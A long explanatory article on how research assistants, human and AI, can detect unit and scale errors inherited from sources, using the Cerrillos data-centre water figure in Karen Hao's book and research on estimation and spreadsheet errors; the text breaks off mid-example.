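# Can language model research assistants catch unit and magnitude errors inherited from sources?

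## What is an inherited unit or magnitude error?

Language model research assistants answer questions by searching for documents, reading them, extracting figures, calculating with those figures and writing up the results with citations. Some of the figures are already wrong in the source. For example, a clerk may put the wrong unit beside a number, making the amount a thousand times too small. A person or research assistant who then copies the figure accurately inherits the error. A sentence about water in *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI and its industry, is a good first example because nearly every step between the source and the printed page is on record.

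### The Cerrillos figure

The sentence was about a data centre that Google proposed to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of roughly 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. Hao wrote that the building could use more than a thousand times as much water in a year as the whole population, and set out the calculation in an endnote. Google's environmental filing listed a water draw of 169 litres per second. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so that comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao's figure for the town's own use in 2019 was 5,097,946 litres, which makes the data centre's annual draw 1,045 times as large.

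The town's figure came from SMAPA, the municipal water utility, which supplied it in reply to a freedom-of-information request. In a correction note of 17 December 2025, Hao (2025) explained that the document labelled the figures "litros de agua" (litres of water), but they were in cubic metres. One cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the town had used 1,000 times as much water as the document showed, and the ratio was 1,000 times too large.

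| | Reading the figure as litres | Reading it as cubic metres |
|---|---|---|
| Town's residential use in 2019 | 5,097,946 litres | 5,097,946,720 litres |
| Use per resident per day | about 0.16 litres | about 159 litres |
| Data centre's maximum draw over a year | 5,329,584,000 litres | 5,329,584,000 litres |
| Data centre divided by town | 1,045 | 1.045 |

The second row exposed the error. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, a November blog post, Andy Masley (2025) divided the town's supposed water consumption by the number of days and residents. About 13,967 litres a day among 88,000 residents is 0.16 litres each for washing, cooking, flushing and drinking combined. An adult needs to drink two to four litres a day. Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and says he is no expert on water, put the average Chilean's municipal water use at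 180 litres a day, close to the corrected figure of 159.

That division reveals an error but not its cause, so Masley made a second comparison. Another SMAPA document put 2019 consumption across its whole service area, some 650,000 people, at 54,148,639 cubic metres. Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of demand there, or about 5.4 million cubic metres. This is close to the 5.1 million "litres" in the endnote, which suggests that the endnote's figure was in cubic metres. A commenter under the post noticed further evidence in the chapter itself. Hao had also described a Google project in Uruguay that would take two million gallons a day, and equated this with the daily use of 55,000 people. That is about 138 litres per person, whereas figures elsewhere in the chapter implied 0.16 litres.

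The book had been out for six months by then. Four fact-checkers had gone through the draft, readers had left nearly a thousand reviews on Amazon, and several major newspapers and magazines had recommended it. The ratio had also begun to spread beyond the book. Three days after the book came out, Hao repeated in an interview for the site Tech Policy Press, *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), that Google proposed to consume "more than a thousand times" what the residents would.

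Hao answered quickly and discussed the source of the number with Masley in the comments under the post. The figures had already looked strange to Hao before publication, and a Chilean journalist working with Hao had asked SMAPA whether it had given cubic metres by mistake. SMAPA never replied. Other Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the story corroborated the numbers, and Hao published them as written. The suspicion was right, but the checking failed to confirm it. If the people who corroborated the figures got them from the same utility, they could vouch for the digits but knew no more than Hao about the unit.

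Hao publicly acknowledged the error later in November, according to a WIRED story that Undark republished. In the December note, Hao thanked Masley, gave the full arithmetic and accepted the criticism that a sense-check of the document would have prevented the mistake. According to the corrected sentence, the data centre could use more water over a year than the entire population of Cerrillos.

Hao confirmed that the mislabelling was in the document, but some later accounts get the cause wrong. Engineering Ethics Blog's *Getting to the Truth about AI Water Use* (2026) states that one of Hao's assistants mistook cubic metres for litres and that Hao later confirmed this. The blog lists Masley's post as its source, and that post contains an early guess that Hao "got her wires crossed", so the blog seems to have inherited an error of its own. The cause matters because comparing the endnote with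 the document would reveal an assistant's misreading of a correct document, but not an error in the document itself.

### Where the 0.22 comes from

Masley's headline figure for the true ratio was 0.22, well below 1.045. The two figures differ because 1.045 is based on the most that Google would have been permitted to draw, 169 litres per second, and not because of litres and cubic metres. Masley found that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which had the same daily maximum, used about 20 per cent of it over a year. Assuming Cerrillos would do the same, he estimated that it would account for roughly 3 per cent of the whole SMAPA system's demand, or the water of 19,500 people. Dividing 19,500 by the town's population of 88,000 gives 0.22.

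Hao declined to apply any such discount. The building was only a proposal, researchers have not agreed on what discount to use, and companies sometimes ask for more water once they are running. In Aragon, Spain, for example, Amazon sought a 48 per cent increase for three existing data centres. Masley has the better evidence on the general point. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, found that data centres' water use on the busiest day is often six times the average day's and sometimes more than ten times, so multiplying a maximum rate by every second in the year usually overstates annual use by a lot. But 20 per cent is a guess from one other site, and "could use" is defensible wording for a permitted maximum. Google halted the project in 2024, after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, so there will be no measurement of the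 building's actual water use.

A permitted maximum and an average draw are different quantities with the same unit, so checking units cannot show which one to use. Readers have still treated the two disputes as one. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) says the data centre "actually uses about 0.22x" the city's water, which presents an estimate for a proposal as the measured consumption of a working building.

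### The terms

A *quantity* is a number together with its unit, such as 169 litres per second. The *unit* is the fixed amount that the number counts. The number in SMAPA's table, 5,097,946.72, was correct, but labelling it "litres" made the quantity wrong.

The *dimension* of a quantity is the kind of thing its unit measures, such as length, energy or volume per time. A *dimension error* is a figure whose unit measures the wrong kind of thing. The usual example is an amount of energy given in kilowatts, which measure the rate of energy flow, instead of kilowatt-hours. Software can catch many dimension errors by checking that both sides of an equation have the same dimension. This check would not have flagged the Cerrillos calculation, because litres and cubic metres both measure volume, and litres divided by litres is a valid ratio.

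What happened in Cerrillos was a *scale error*: a figure of the right dimension that is wrong by a factor of ten or more. Its size is easiest to give as a *log error*, the base-10 logarithm of the stated value divided by the true one:

$$\text{log error} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{stated value}}{\text{true value}}\right)$$

The figure for the town's consumption was a thousand times too small, so its log error is −3. The book's ratio had that figure in its denominator, so the ratio was a thousand times too large. Its log error is +3, so both errors have size 3.

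Logarithms also make a compound error easy to separate into its parts, since factors that multiply have logarithms that add. Masley claimed the book was off by a factor of 4,500, a log error of about 3.65. The wrong unit accounts for 3 of that. The remaining 0.65, a factor of 4.5, comes from the dispute about permits and is too small to count as a scale error even if Masley is right.

An *inherited error* is an error in a source that a later writer or model repeats unchanged. It can be of any kind, but scale errors are the ones that someone has a decent chance of noticing without knowing the correct answer. To notice one, Masley needed only a rough idea of how much water a person uses. Fermi estimates, which are meant to be right to about a factor of ten, rely on the same kind of knowledge.

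### Where an error can enter

A figure can go wrong in the source, in the reading of the source, or in the calculation that follows. The Cerrillos affair includes an example of each.

The error in the source is in SMAPA's document, though it is less clear-cut than a wrong unit printed in a table heading. In the translation that Hao posted, the word "liters" appears in the original request, which the utility had pasted at the top of its reply. The answer below it introduces the table only as "the amounts", and, as Masley pointed out to Hao, the numbers carried no unit. A careful reader would still have assumed litres, because someone had asked for litres and nothing in the reply indicated another unit. Units often appear at some distance from their numbers like this, and whoever extracts a number has to decide which unit goes with it.

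The error in reading came a few pages earlier in the same chapter. Hao had written that AI demand could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing a study from the University of California, Riverside. That study's figure, 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, was for withdrawal. Han and colleagues define withdrawal as all the water taken from a source, and consumption as the part that does not return because it evaporates or otherwise leaves. Masley noted that the study's estimate of consumption, 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, was in the next sentence. As a statement about consumption, the book's figure was about eleven times too large. This is a scale error with a log error of 1.04, although every unit was correct. Hao's December note changed "consume" to "use".

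Masley's own post contains a small calculation error. He converts a million gallons a day to 3,800,000 litres a day, and that to 1,767,000,000 litres a year, but 3,800,000 times 365 is 1,387,000,000. The error is harmless, since either figure is about 3 per cent of the utility's total. With a log error of 0.1, it is far too small to look implausible, but redoing the multiplication reveals it immediately.

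Each of these needs a different remedy. Repeating the arithmetic catches errors in calculation, and going back to the source catches errors in reading. Neither catches an error in the source itself. Dividing 5,329,584,000 by 5,097,946 does give 1,045, and the document did give that number in answer to a question about litres, so both checks would pass.

### Faithful and true

A statement is faithful if it agrees with its source and true if it agrees with the world. Professional fact-checkers spend much of their effort on faithfulness, because they can open and read a source. In the acknowledgements, Hao thanks the four fact-checkers for "cross-checking the labyrinth of details against documents and sources". This is a *faithfulness check*, which compares a statement with the source it cites and assumes the source is right. Masley's division was a *plausibility check*, which compares a figure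 with what is independently known or estimated about the world.

Checking whether a figure is plausible cannot replace comparing it with the document it came from. Suppose someone read the unit correctly but swapped two digits, writing 5,907,946 cubic metres instead of 5,097,946. That would give each resident 184 litres a day, which is plausible but wrong, and only a comparison with the document would reveal the error.

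An inherited error tends to look better supported than most claims. The Cerrillos number came in writing from the public body responsible for the water, as recorded in an endnote, and other journalists backed it up. It had seven digits before the decimal point and two after. All of this was evidence that Hao had the right number, but hardly any of it helped establish the unit. The decimals even suggested cubic metres rather than litres, since a hundredth of a litre is about two teaspoons, an absurd precision for a town's water over a year, whereas a hundredth of a cubic metre is ten litres.

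A research assistant that found the same document could report a wrong ratio without inventing anything or making a mistake of its own. If asked how the proposed data centre's water consumption compares with the town's, it would search for the town's figure and find SMAPA's reply. It would read the Spanish correctly, extract 5,097,946.72 and attach litres, the only unit shown. It would then convert the data centre's 169 litres per second to a yearly total, divide that by the town's figure, and report a ratio of 1,045 with a link to an official document. A person who followed the link would find the town's figure there. Researchers have measured how often models repeat wrong figures in this way.

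The error is harder to catch one step further on, in the Tech Policy Press interview, which contains the thousandfold ratio but neither the town's consumption nor its population. An assistant that had only the transcript could not repeat the division that gave 0.16 litres. It could still reason from the ratio, as Masley also did, that a thousand times the use of 88,000 people is the use of 88 million, more than four times the population of Chile. If it had found both the book and the interview, it might well take them for two sources in agreement, although the interview is only the book's author repeating the figure.

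## How can a wrong figure be recognised without knowing the right one?

Masley caught the Cerrillos error with only a rough idea of how much water a person uses. With this kind of knowledge, a checker can recognise many wrong figures using four checks: matching dimensions, rescaling to a familiar unit, making a Fermi estimate before looking at the figure, and comparing the figure with one from an independent source.

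An invented example can illustrate all four. A report gives the electricity use of a town of 50,000 people as 90,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. Whoever typed the table meant megawatt-hours (MWh), which are a thousand times larger. The town actually uses 90 million kWh a year, so the printed figure has a log error of −3.

### Four checks on one figure

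To match dimensions, the checker writes out each number's unit and checks that it measures the right kind of quantity. A year's electricity use is an amount of energy, which kilowatt-hours measure, so the invented figure passes. The check is quick and requires no knowledge of towns, but it misses every scale error and would have missed the confusion of litres with cubic metres in Cerrillos.

Rescaling means dividing a figure until it describes something within a person's experience. An annual total of 90,000 kWh for 50,000 people is 1.8 kWh each, or about 5 watt-hours a day, which would run a 10-watt bulb for half an hour and nothing else. If the unit were megawatt-hours, each person's share would be about 5 kWh a day, which is an ordinary amount.

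The division brings in a second number, though, and the absurd result does not show which of the two is wrong. A village of 50 people misprinted as a town of 50,000 would produce the same 1.8 kWh. Dividing by population also assumes that the quantity grows with population. *The fallacy of global comparisons based on per capita measures* criticises this habit in comparisons between countries, and the habit can mislead about towns too. A town with an aluminium smelter may use dozens of times as much electricity per resident as its neighbour, even when every unit is correct.

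A Fermi estimate builds the expected figure from a few familiar quantities. Here, 50,000 people make about 20,000 households. If each household uses 8 kWh a day, together they use about 58 million kWh a year. Shops, schools and workplaces might double that to roughly 120 million. The checker looks at the report only after making this estimate. The estimate is about 1,300 times the printed figure, but only 1.3 times as large if that figure is read as megawatt-hours.

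It matters that the checker makes the estimate before seeing the reported figure, because every input is a guess. A checker who has already seen the figure can adjust three inputs by a factor of two each without feeling dishonest, which can move the result by a factor of eight, nearly enough to hide a tenfold error. Even an honest estimate can't reveal an error smaller than its own uncertainty, which can be very large in an unfamiliar field.

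The remaining check is to compare the figure with one that somebody else arrived at separately. Suppose the regional grid operator reports that 600,000 people used 1.1 billion kWh. The town has a twelfth of those people, so its share would be about 92 million kWh. This is within 2 per cent of a thousand times the printed figure, which suggests a wrong unit rather than a faulty meter. A newspaper that took its number from the report being checked would be no help, because it would repeat the error.

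Two figures can also share an error because the same person filled in both. Italy's 1999 water survey asked each municipality how much water it had supplied and how much it had invoiced, both in thousands of cubic metres. Marco Di Zio, Ugo Guarnera and Orietta Luzi, of Italy's national statistical institute, analysed 2,041 of the replies in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005). They classified 215 municipalities (10.5 per cent) as having reported both volumes a thousand times too high, and only 26 (1.3 per cent) as having got just one wrong. Some officials had probably answered in cubic metres or litres.

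Statistical offices usually look for such errors with graphs and limits on the ratio between two answers, as Di Zio and co-authors (2007) describe in a follow-up. A limit on invoiced water divided by supplied water would catch the 26 but miss the 215, because the two thousandfold errors cancel. Dividing each volume by the population exposes both kinds of error. A ratio is a good check only when one of its two numbers is already reliable. For a survey of labour costs at about 12,000 Italian firms, the institute therefore began by checking employee numbers against business registers.

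### How much suspicion a gap deserves

The printed figure for the invented town is about 1,000 times smaller than the Fermi estimate. Either the report contains a slip or the estimate is badly off. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each, based on how good the checker's estimates are and how common slips are.

Let *D* be the gap between the stated figure and the checker's estimate in log10 units, so a tenfold gap gives *D* = 1. Let *s* be the spread of the checker's estimates, measured as the standard deviation of their errors in the same units. About two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth when *s* is 0.5, and within a factor of ten when *s* is 1.

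If the figure is sound, the whole gap is due to error in the checker's estimate. On a normal curve, an error of that size has a likelihood proportional to exp(−*D*²/2*s*²). If the figure contains a slip of exactly *D* decades in that direction, the slip explains the whole gap and the estimate was exactly right, which has a likelihood proportional to exp(0), or 1. The second likelihood divided by the first is exp(*D*²/2*s*²), which is how many times better a slip explains the gap than a bad estimate does.

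It remains to multiply by the prior odds, which are the odds of such a slip before anyone looks at the size of the figure. Taking them as about 1 in 500, for illustration, gives:

$$\text{posterior odds of a slip} \approx \frac{1}{500}\exp\left(\frac{D^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

| Gap *D* | Spread *s* | exp(*D*²/2*s*²) | Posterior odds of a slip | Probability of a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (thousandfold) | 0.5 | about 66 million | about 131,000 to 1 | near certainty |
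| 3 (thousandfold) | 1 | about 90 | about 0.18 to 1 | about 15% |
| 1 (tenfold) | 0.5 | about 7.4 | about 0.015 to 1 | about 1.5% |

A checker can therefore catch a thousandfold error only with a tight estimate. Doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 lowers the checker's confidence that the figure is a slip from near certainty to 15 per cent. A Fermi estimate that is "right to about a factor of ten" has a spread of around 1, which makes it weak evidence of a slip. The electricity estimate is tighter because most people know roughly what a household uses. A slip is at least as likely as not only when the spread is below about 0.85 for a thousandfold gap, or below about 0.28 for a tenfold one. An estimate with a spread of 0.28 is usually within a factor of two, and few people can estimate a quantity they have never looked up that closely.

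Tenfold errors often escape for this reason, unless the checker can find something better than a guess. A comparable figure from elsewhere, such as the grid operator's, might have a spread of only 0.2, in which case a tenfold gap gives odds of more than 500 to 1 in favour of a slip. Averaging several estimates also helps if their errors are independent, which they are not if all the estimates rest on the same guess about households. The average of four independent estimates, each with a spread of 0.5, has a spread of 0.25, and this raises the probability that a tenfold gap is a slip from 1.5 per cent to about 86 per cent.

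Even a low probability of error can justify checking the source. If a figure has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong by a factor of a thousand and a whole argument rests on it, it is worth spending ten minutes to find another source. The Italian statisticians similarly ranked their records by the chance that the method had sorted a record wrongly and the damage this would do to the national total. They expected that correcting two records by hand would keep the remaining unit errors below 0.1 per cent of the totals.

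### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the checker's errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and centred on the truth, so a checker who always guesses low will misjudge which figures are wrong. The checker also has to know the spread of those errors. Someone who believes it is 0.5 when it is really 1 will report near certainty when the correct probability is 15 per cent.

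The odds of 131,000 to 1 also assume only two explanations, a correct figure of the ordinary kind or a slip of exactly the size of the gap. The best reason to distrust those odds is that other explanations exist. Suppose one figure in 5,000 is correct but very unusual, perhaps because the "town" is a new development with homes for 50,000 and hardly anyone living there yet. Such a place would produce the same gap as a slip, and slips are only ten times as common, so the odds fall to about ten to one. A slip is still the best explanation, but the checker should read the source before changing the number.

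The 1 in 500 is also an assumption, and it can be far too low. In the Italian survey, about one in nine of the supplied-water figures was a thousand times too high, so the prior odds are 1 to 8. Those odds raise the middle row of the table from 15 per cent to about 92 per cent. A figure from a form that asks for thousands of cubic metres therefore deserves much more suspicion than one from a utility's audited accounts.

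The method in the *Survey Methodology* paper is a fuller version of the same calculation. It takes the logarithm of each answer, treats a unit error as a fixed shift of log 1,000, and calculates the probability that a record belongs to the shifted group. It estimates the typical value, the spread and the frequency of unit errors from all the records together, rather than relying on one person's guess. The Italian institute, Istat, now offers the method as free software.

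Di Zio, Guarnera and Luzi also tested the method on data whose logarithms do not follow a normal curve. On simulated data with thousandfold slips, it sorted 98.5 per cent of records correctly when the logarithms were normal, 97.5 per cent when extreme values were more common, and 95.6 per cent when the data were lopsided as well. The real water data had too many extreme values for a normal curve, yet among the records not set aside for review, the method correctly sorted all 1,911 that had either no error or only thousandfold ones. It did worse on 57 records with other kinds of error, mistaking 12 of them for thousandfold slips, apparently because some answers were wrong by a factor of 100 or 10,000, which the model did not include. The statisticians also expect problems when the true values form two separate groups, as men's and women's incomes may.

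### How good are people's estimates?

Human estimates of country populations give some idea of how far off estimates tend to be. Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024), in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, asked 286 German speakers to estimate the populations of 32 countries each in one experiment, and another 592 to estimate 46 each in a second. The average participant's median absolute log error was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, a factor of about 2.3.

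If the errors are normal and centred on the truth, a median of 0.36 implies a spread of about 0.53. A typical participant could then easily catch a thousandfold slip in a country's population, but would give a tenfold slip a probability of only about 1 per cent. Accuracy varied widely, and the least accurate participant in the first experiment had a median error of 1.12, which implies a spread of about 1.7. That participant would give even a thousandfold slip a probability of only about 1 per cent.

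Participants who had taken more interest in country populations made better estimates, as did those who were better at placing numbers on a line, but the link with interest was about four times as strong. Kreis and colleagues measured interest with a single question about how often people had engaged with the topic, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that knowing about water matters more for checking water figures than being good with numbers in general.

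Many people also misjudge large numbers. In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), Landy and two colleagues asked American adults to place numbers between a thousand and a trillion on a line. About half spaced them correctly. Nearly all the others put one million about halfway between one thousand and one billion, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. They seemed to treat "thousand, million, billion, trillion" as evenly spaced steps. According to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, about 35 per cent of participants followed this pattern. Many of them could compare 2 million with 800 million fairly well but treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly the same. Writing out the zeros did not help.

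Kreis and colleagues found no such weakness. Their participants placed numbers about as accurately on a line up to 100 million as on one up to 1,000. But participants may have crossed off the zeros, and the line stopped short of a billion, so nobody had to move from one number word to the next. That move matters for unit errors, because a thousandfold error seems small to a reader who feels that a billion comes just after a million.

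### Does dividing by population help?

Dividing a large number by the population makes it smaller and usually more familiar. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) tested whether this helps people tell apart the costs of government programmes. In one experiment, 401 people saw the costs of eight programmes, either as national totals or per person, and then ranked them from memory. Those who saw national totals ordered 17.9 of the 28 possible pairs correctly on average, and those who saw costs per person ordered 19.2. Guessing would give an average of 14. In another experiment, 399 people chose between pairs of programmes. They chose the cheaper one 63 per cent of the time when costs were national totals and 69 per cent when costs were per person.

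These gains are real but small. Another 399 people did the ranking task, some of them with costs in "capitol domes", an unfamiliar unit worth $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. Those given domes ordered 19.9 pairs correctly, against 18.3 for those given national totals, so smaller numbers help people rank costs even when the unit is unfamiliar. Spotting an error, however, requires a sense of what the figure should be. People can recognise 0.16 litres of water a day as absurd because they know roughly how much a person needs, but they don't know how many domes a programme should cost.

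In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) asked online workers to write short comparisons for numbers in news articles. For a sentence saying that Americans own almost 300 million firearms, the top-rated comparison was that this is about one for every person in the United States. In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants, such comparisons helped people remember numbers they had read, estimate numbers they had not, and detect numbers the researchers had altered. This is the most direct evidence that rescaling helps ordinary readers catch wrong figures, but it comes from only a handful of comparisons. Those comparisons were also written by other people, whereas a reader who sees a figure on its own has to think of dividing it.

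In *To Put That in Perspective*, a follow-up with more than 1,000 participants, Riederer and colleagues found that comparisons still improved comprehension six weeks later. In *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) tested a simple rule, dividing every dollar amount by the US population, against a system that picked a fitting comparison from more than ten thousand Wikipedia items. The rule did about as well on average. However, the judges were playing editors who wanted readable articles and were not looking for mistakes.

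### Can people learn to check?

Courses and textbooks on estimation teach these habits by example. *Millions, Billions, Zillions*, by the computer scientist Brian Kernighan, is largely a collection of published numbers that simple arithmetic shows to be wrong. Times Higher Education's *Books editor's blog* cites a 1996 advice column's claim that Americans receive almost two million tons of junk mail daily. There were about 265 million Americans at the time, so that would be about 15 pounds (7 kilograms) per person per day. The figure is believable for a whole year, so "daily" was probably a slip for "per year". The blog also notes how many leading newspapers in the book had to correct "millions" to "billions" or the reverse.

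There are fewer trials of such teaching than textbooks on it. Ranney, Rinne and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 55 first-year journalism graduate students, using a module on numbers and evidence that took 4.5 hours of class and 20 hours of homework. *More Numerate*, SRI International's account of the project, reports that even this short course produced worthwhile results, but that the students would have needed a longer one to get better at estimating, and particularly at criticising their own first estimates. That is a serious gap when checking figures, because a checker who never doubts their own estimate will misjudge how far off it could be.

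The narrower skill of judging very large magnitudes may be easier to teach. *Dealing with Big Numbers* describes a training activity that relates such magnitudes to one another through a series of scales, each nested inside the next. The training made people's estimates of both times and distances more accurate, and what they learned on one kind of magnitude carried over to another.

Physics students learn similar checks. They confirm that both sides of an equation have the same units, and they try a special case, such as a slope of zero, for which they already know the answer. Warren points out in *Impact of teaching students to use evaluation strategies* that students without these habits depend on a teacher, a textbook or a classmate to find their mistakes. In *Evaluation as a Means for Learning Physics* (2005), Warren describes activities that teach when, why and how to use such checks,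 and a trial of them with a comparison group in two large introductory courses.

Trying a special case to check an answer does not come naturally to students. *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis* reports interviews with eleven students in their first term of physics. One problem was meant to encourage them to try a special case, but none did, although six were on a course that regularly asked them to reflect on their homework. Students tend to find checking units easier, but that check misses scale errors.

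The special-case check works on published figures. If everyone in a country of 50 million used as little electricity as the invented town's residents, the country would need 90 million kWh a year. One large power station, running at a million kilowatts, produces that in less than four days.

Knowing how to check a figure helps only if the reader sees a reason to check it. Baker and Wagner note that many people do not routinely compare new information with what they already know. In two experiments, they put false facts into either the main clause or a subordinate clause, and people were less likely to report those in the subordinate clause. Background figures often appear in subordinate clauses. Appelman's *Numbers in News Articles* reports an experiment with 300 people in which several struggled to recall or recognise the numbers and the mathematical errors in news stories. Some also saw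 errors that were not there, and thought less of the article and its sources as a result.

### Errors that pass all four checks

Some wrong figures are too close to the truth to be recognised this way. Writing miles for kilometres changes a distance by a factor of 1.6, a log error of 0.21. With a spread of 0.5, the formula raises the probability of a slip from 0.20 to only 0.22 per cent. To raise that probability to 50 per cent, the checker would have to estimate the distance to within about 14 per cent, and would then have little need for the source.

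Errors of a small factor can still be disastrous. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one piece of software supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds, a factor of 4.45. Comparing dimensions would not have caught the error, since both units measure impulse.

A figure can also have the right unit and the wrong definition. The invented town's 90 million kWh might cover homes only, or homes and businesses together. It might be the electricity the network delivered, or the amount power stations generated before losses. All of these are measured in kWh and plausible for a town of 50,000, so a report can easily mislabel one as another. The elevenfold error in Hao's book, which came from confusing water withdrawal with consumption, was large for an error of this type, and many are under a factor of two. An independent source may reveal a disagreement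 but cannot settle it if it uses a third definition, so the checker has to read what each source counted.

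## How well do people find errors in spreadsheets?

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding a typed number, a label or a formula that calculates from other cells. One wrong cell can change every result that depends on it, and people then copy those results elsewhere. In 2010, for example, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a finding that growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90 per cent of GDP. Governments cited it widely to justify austerity. Other economists later obtained the spreadsheet and found that an averaging formula left out five countries, as Thorne and Collins recount in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (2026).

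Researchers know more about spreadsheet errors than about most other sources of wrong numbers, because spreadsheets are easy to study. An experimenter can plant errors in a sheet and count how many of them people find, or give a class a problem with a known answer and see who gets it wrong. A working spreadsheet also keeps its formulas, so an auditor can retrace how someone reached a figure years earlier.

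### How common are errors?

Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected research on spreadsheet errors for decades. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) compiled 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9 per cent of cells contained an error.

That sounds low, but a result usually depends on many cells. If each of *n* cells has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, the probability of at least one error on the way to the result is:

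$$P = 1-(1-e)^n$$

With *e* at 3.9 per cent, this comes to 63 per cent for 25 cells and 98 per cent for 100. Audits of spreadsheets in real use have also found errors in most of them. Panko lists 85 that auditors, mostly commercial firms, had inspected for several days each, and 94 per cent contained errors.

Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson, of Dartmouth College's business school, found fewer errors. Their first audit covered 50 working spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. They spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, and *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests that they may have missed some. Counting rules also affect error rates. Each error the Dartmouth group found affected about ten cells, according to *Error Estimation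 in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), whereas Panko counts an error once however often someone copies it, as *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) explains. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, the Dartmouth group warned against applying laboratory error rates uncritically to working spreadsheets.

The group's second audit, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007), is more informative because it measured how much each error mattered. It examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet separately, pooled their findings and reviewed every suspicious item with the spreadsheet's builder. Of 381 suspicious items, 117 were errors. The rest, about seven in ten, were poor practice or not problems at all. Nine spreadsheets had no errors.

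Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing, often because the wrong cell held the same value as the right one. Among the 66 errors whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10 per cent and only four by more than 100 per cent. Most of the errors were therefore much too small for a reader to notice from the size of the result, although one came to more than $100 million.

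The paper also misprints its own total once. It gives 117 errors in two places but 177 in a third, in a sentence that subtracts 47 and gets 70. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008), which discusses these results, reports 177 errors, 79 of them with an impact. It seems to have inherited the misprint and also changed the 70 to 79. A reader couldn't tell from general knowledge that 177 was too high, but could catch the misprint in the original paper by checking the subtraction, since 177 minus 47 is 130, not 70.

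### What do inspectors miss?

Dennis Galletta and colleagues ran two of the early experiments with seeded errors. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that inspectors working alone found 51 per cent of the errors in one and 66 per cent in the other. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives 56 per cent for the first. The inspectors in that experiment included qualified accountants and MBA students, and the accountants did slightly better. People with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner than beginners but found no more errors.

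Panko used a similar sheet in 1999 and had people inspect it first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 per cent of the errors and groups found 83 per cent. The groups gained only by combining their lists, and found no new errors by talking. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) supports this. Its participants never met, but combining the results within each possible trio gave an average of 81 per cent.

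If three inspectors each had an independent 63 per cent chance of catching any given error, together they would catch 95 per cent of errors. The groups actually caught 83 per cent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Groups still help most with the hard errors, as Panko points out in *Thinking is Bad* (2008), since almost anyone will catch the easy ones. But if only one inspector in ten notices an error, three inspectors will miss it about 73 per cent of the time.

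In a 2004 experiment that Panko describes, Anderson planted 14 errors in a spreadsheet and asked experienced developers to find them. Fewer than 10 per cent found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60 per cent found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. Across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants, the average detection rate was 60 per cent.

Which errors people miss depends on the kind. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, divides them into three:

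- **Mechanical errors** are slips, such as mistyping a number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell.
- **Logic errors** come from choosing the wrong calculation or writing the right one incorrectly.
- **Omission errors** leave out something the model needs.

Inspectors catch close to 90 per cent of mechanical errors in short formulas. They do far worse on logic errors, omissions and anything in a long formula. Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no wrong cell to see, so the inspector has to think of what should be there. They can also be common. In one experiment where people built their own spreadsheets, 31 per cent of the errors were omissions, 45 per cent were in logic and 23 per cent were mechanical. In another, 53 per cent were omissions, largely because the instructions packed crew sizes and working hours into two short sentences and people forgot to multiply by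 one or the other.

People also overestimate the accuracy of their own spreadsheets. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, the median participant estimated a 10 per cent chance of having made an error, but 86 per cent of participants had made one. When they were told this in class and asked who was among the successful 14 per cent, well over half raised their hands. Inspectors may be less confident about somebody else's work, but after finding some errors they still have no way of seeing how many are left.

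### Can software check the labels?

Some programs look for errors by checking whether a formula combines things that belong together. Martin Erwig and Margaret Burnett proposed using the row and column headers that people already type. They call any such label a "unit", so "apples" and "May" are units as well as "litres". *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) describes their rules and a later program, UCheck, which identifies header cells automatically. Robin Abraham and Erwig developed the method for finding headers from the layout.

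An invented sheet of water deliveries shows how the rules work:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Month | Homes | Shops |
| **2** | May | 400 | 90 |
| **3** | June | 420 | 95 |

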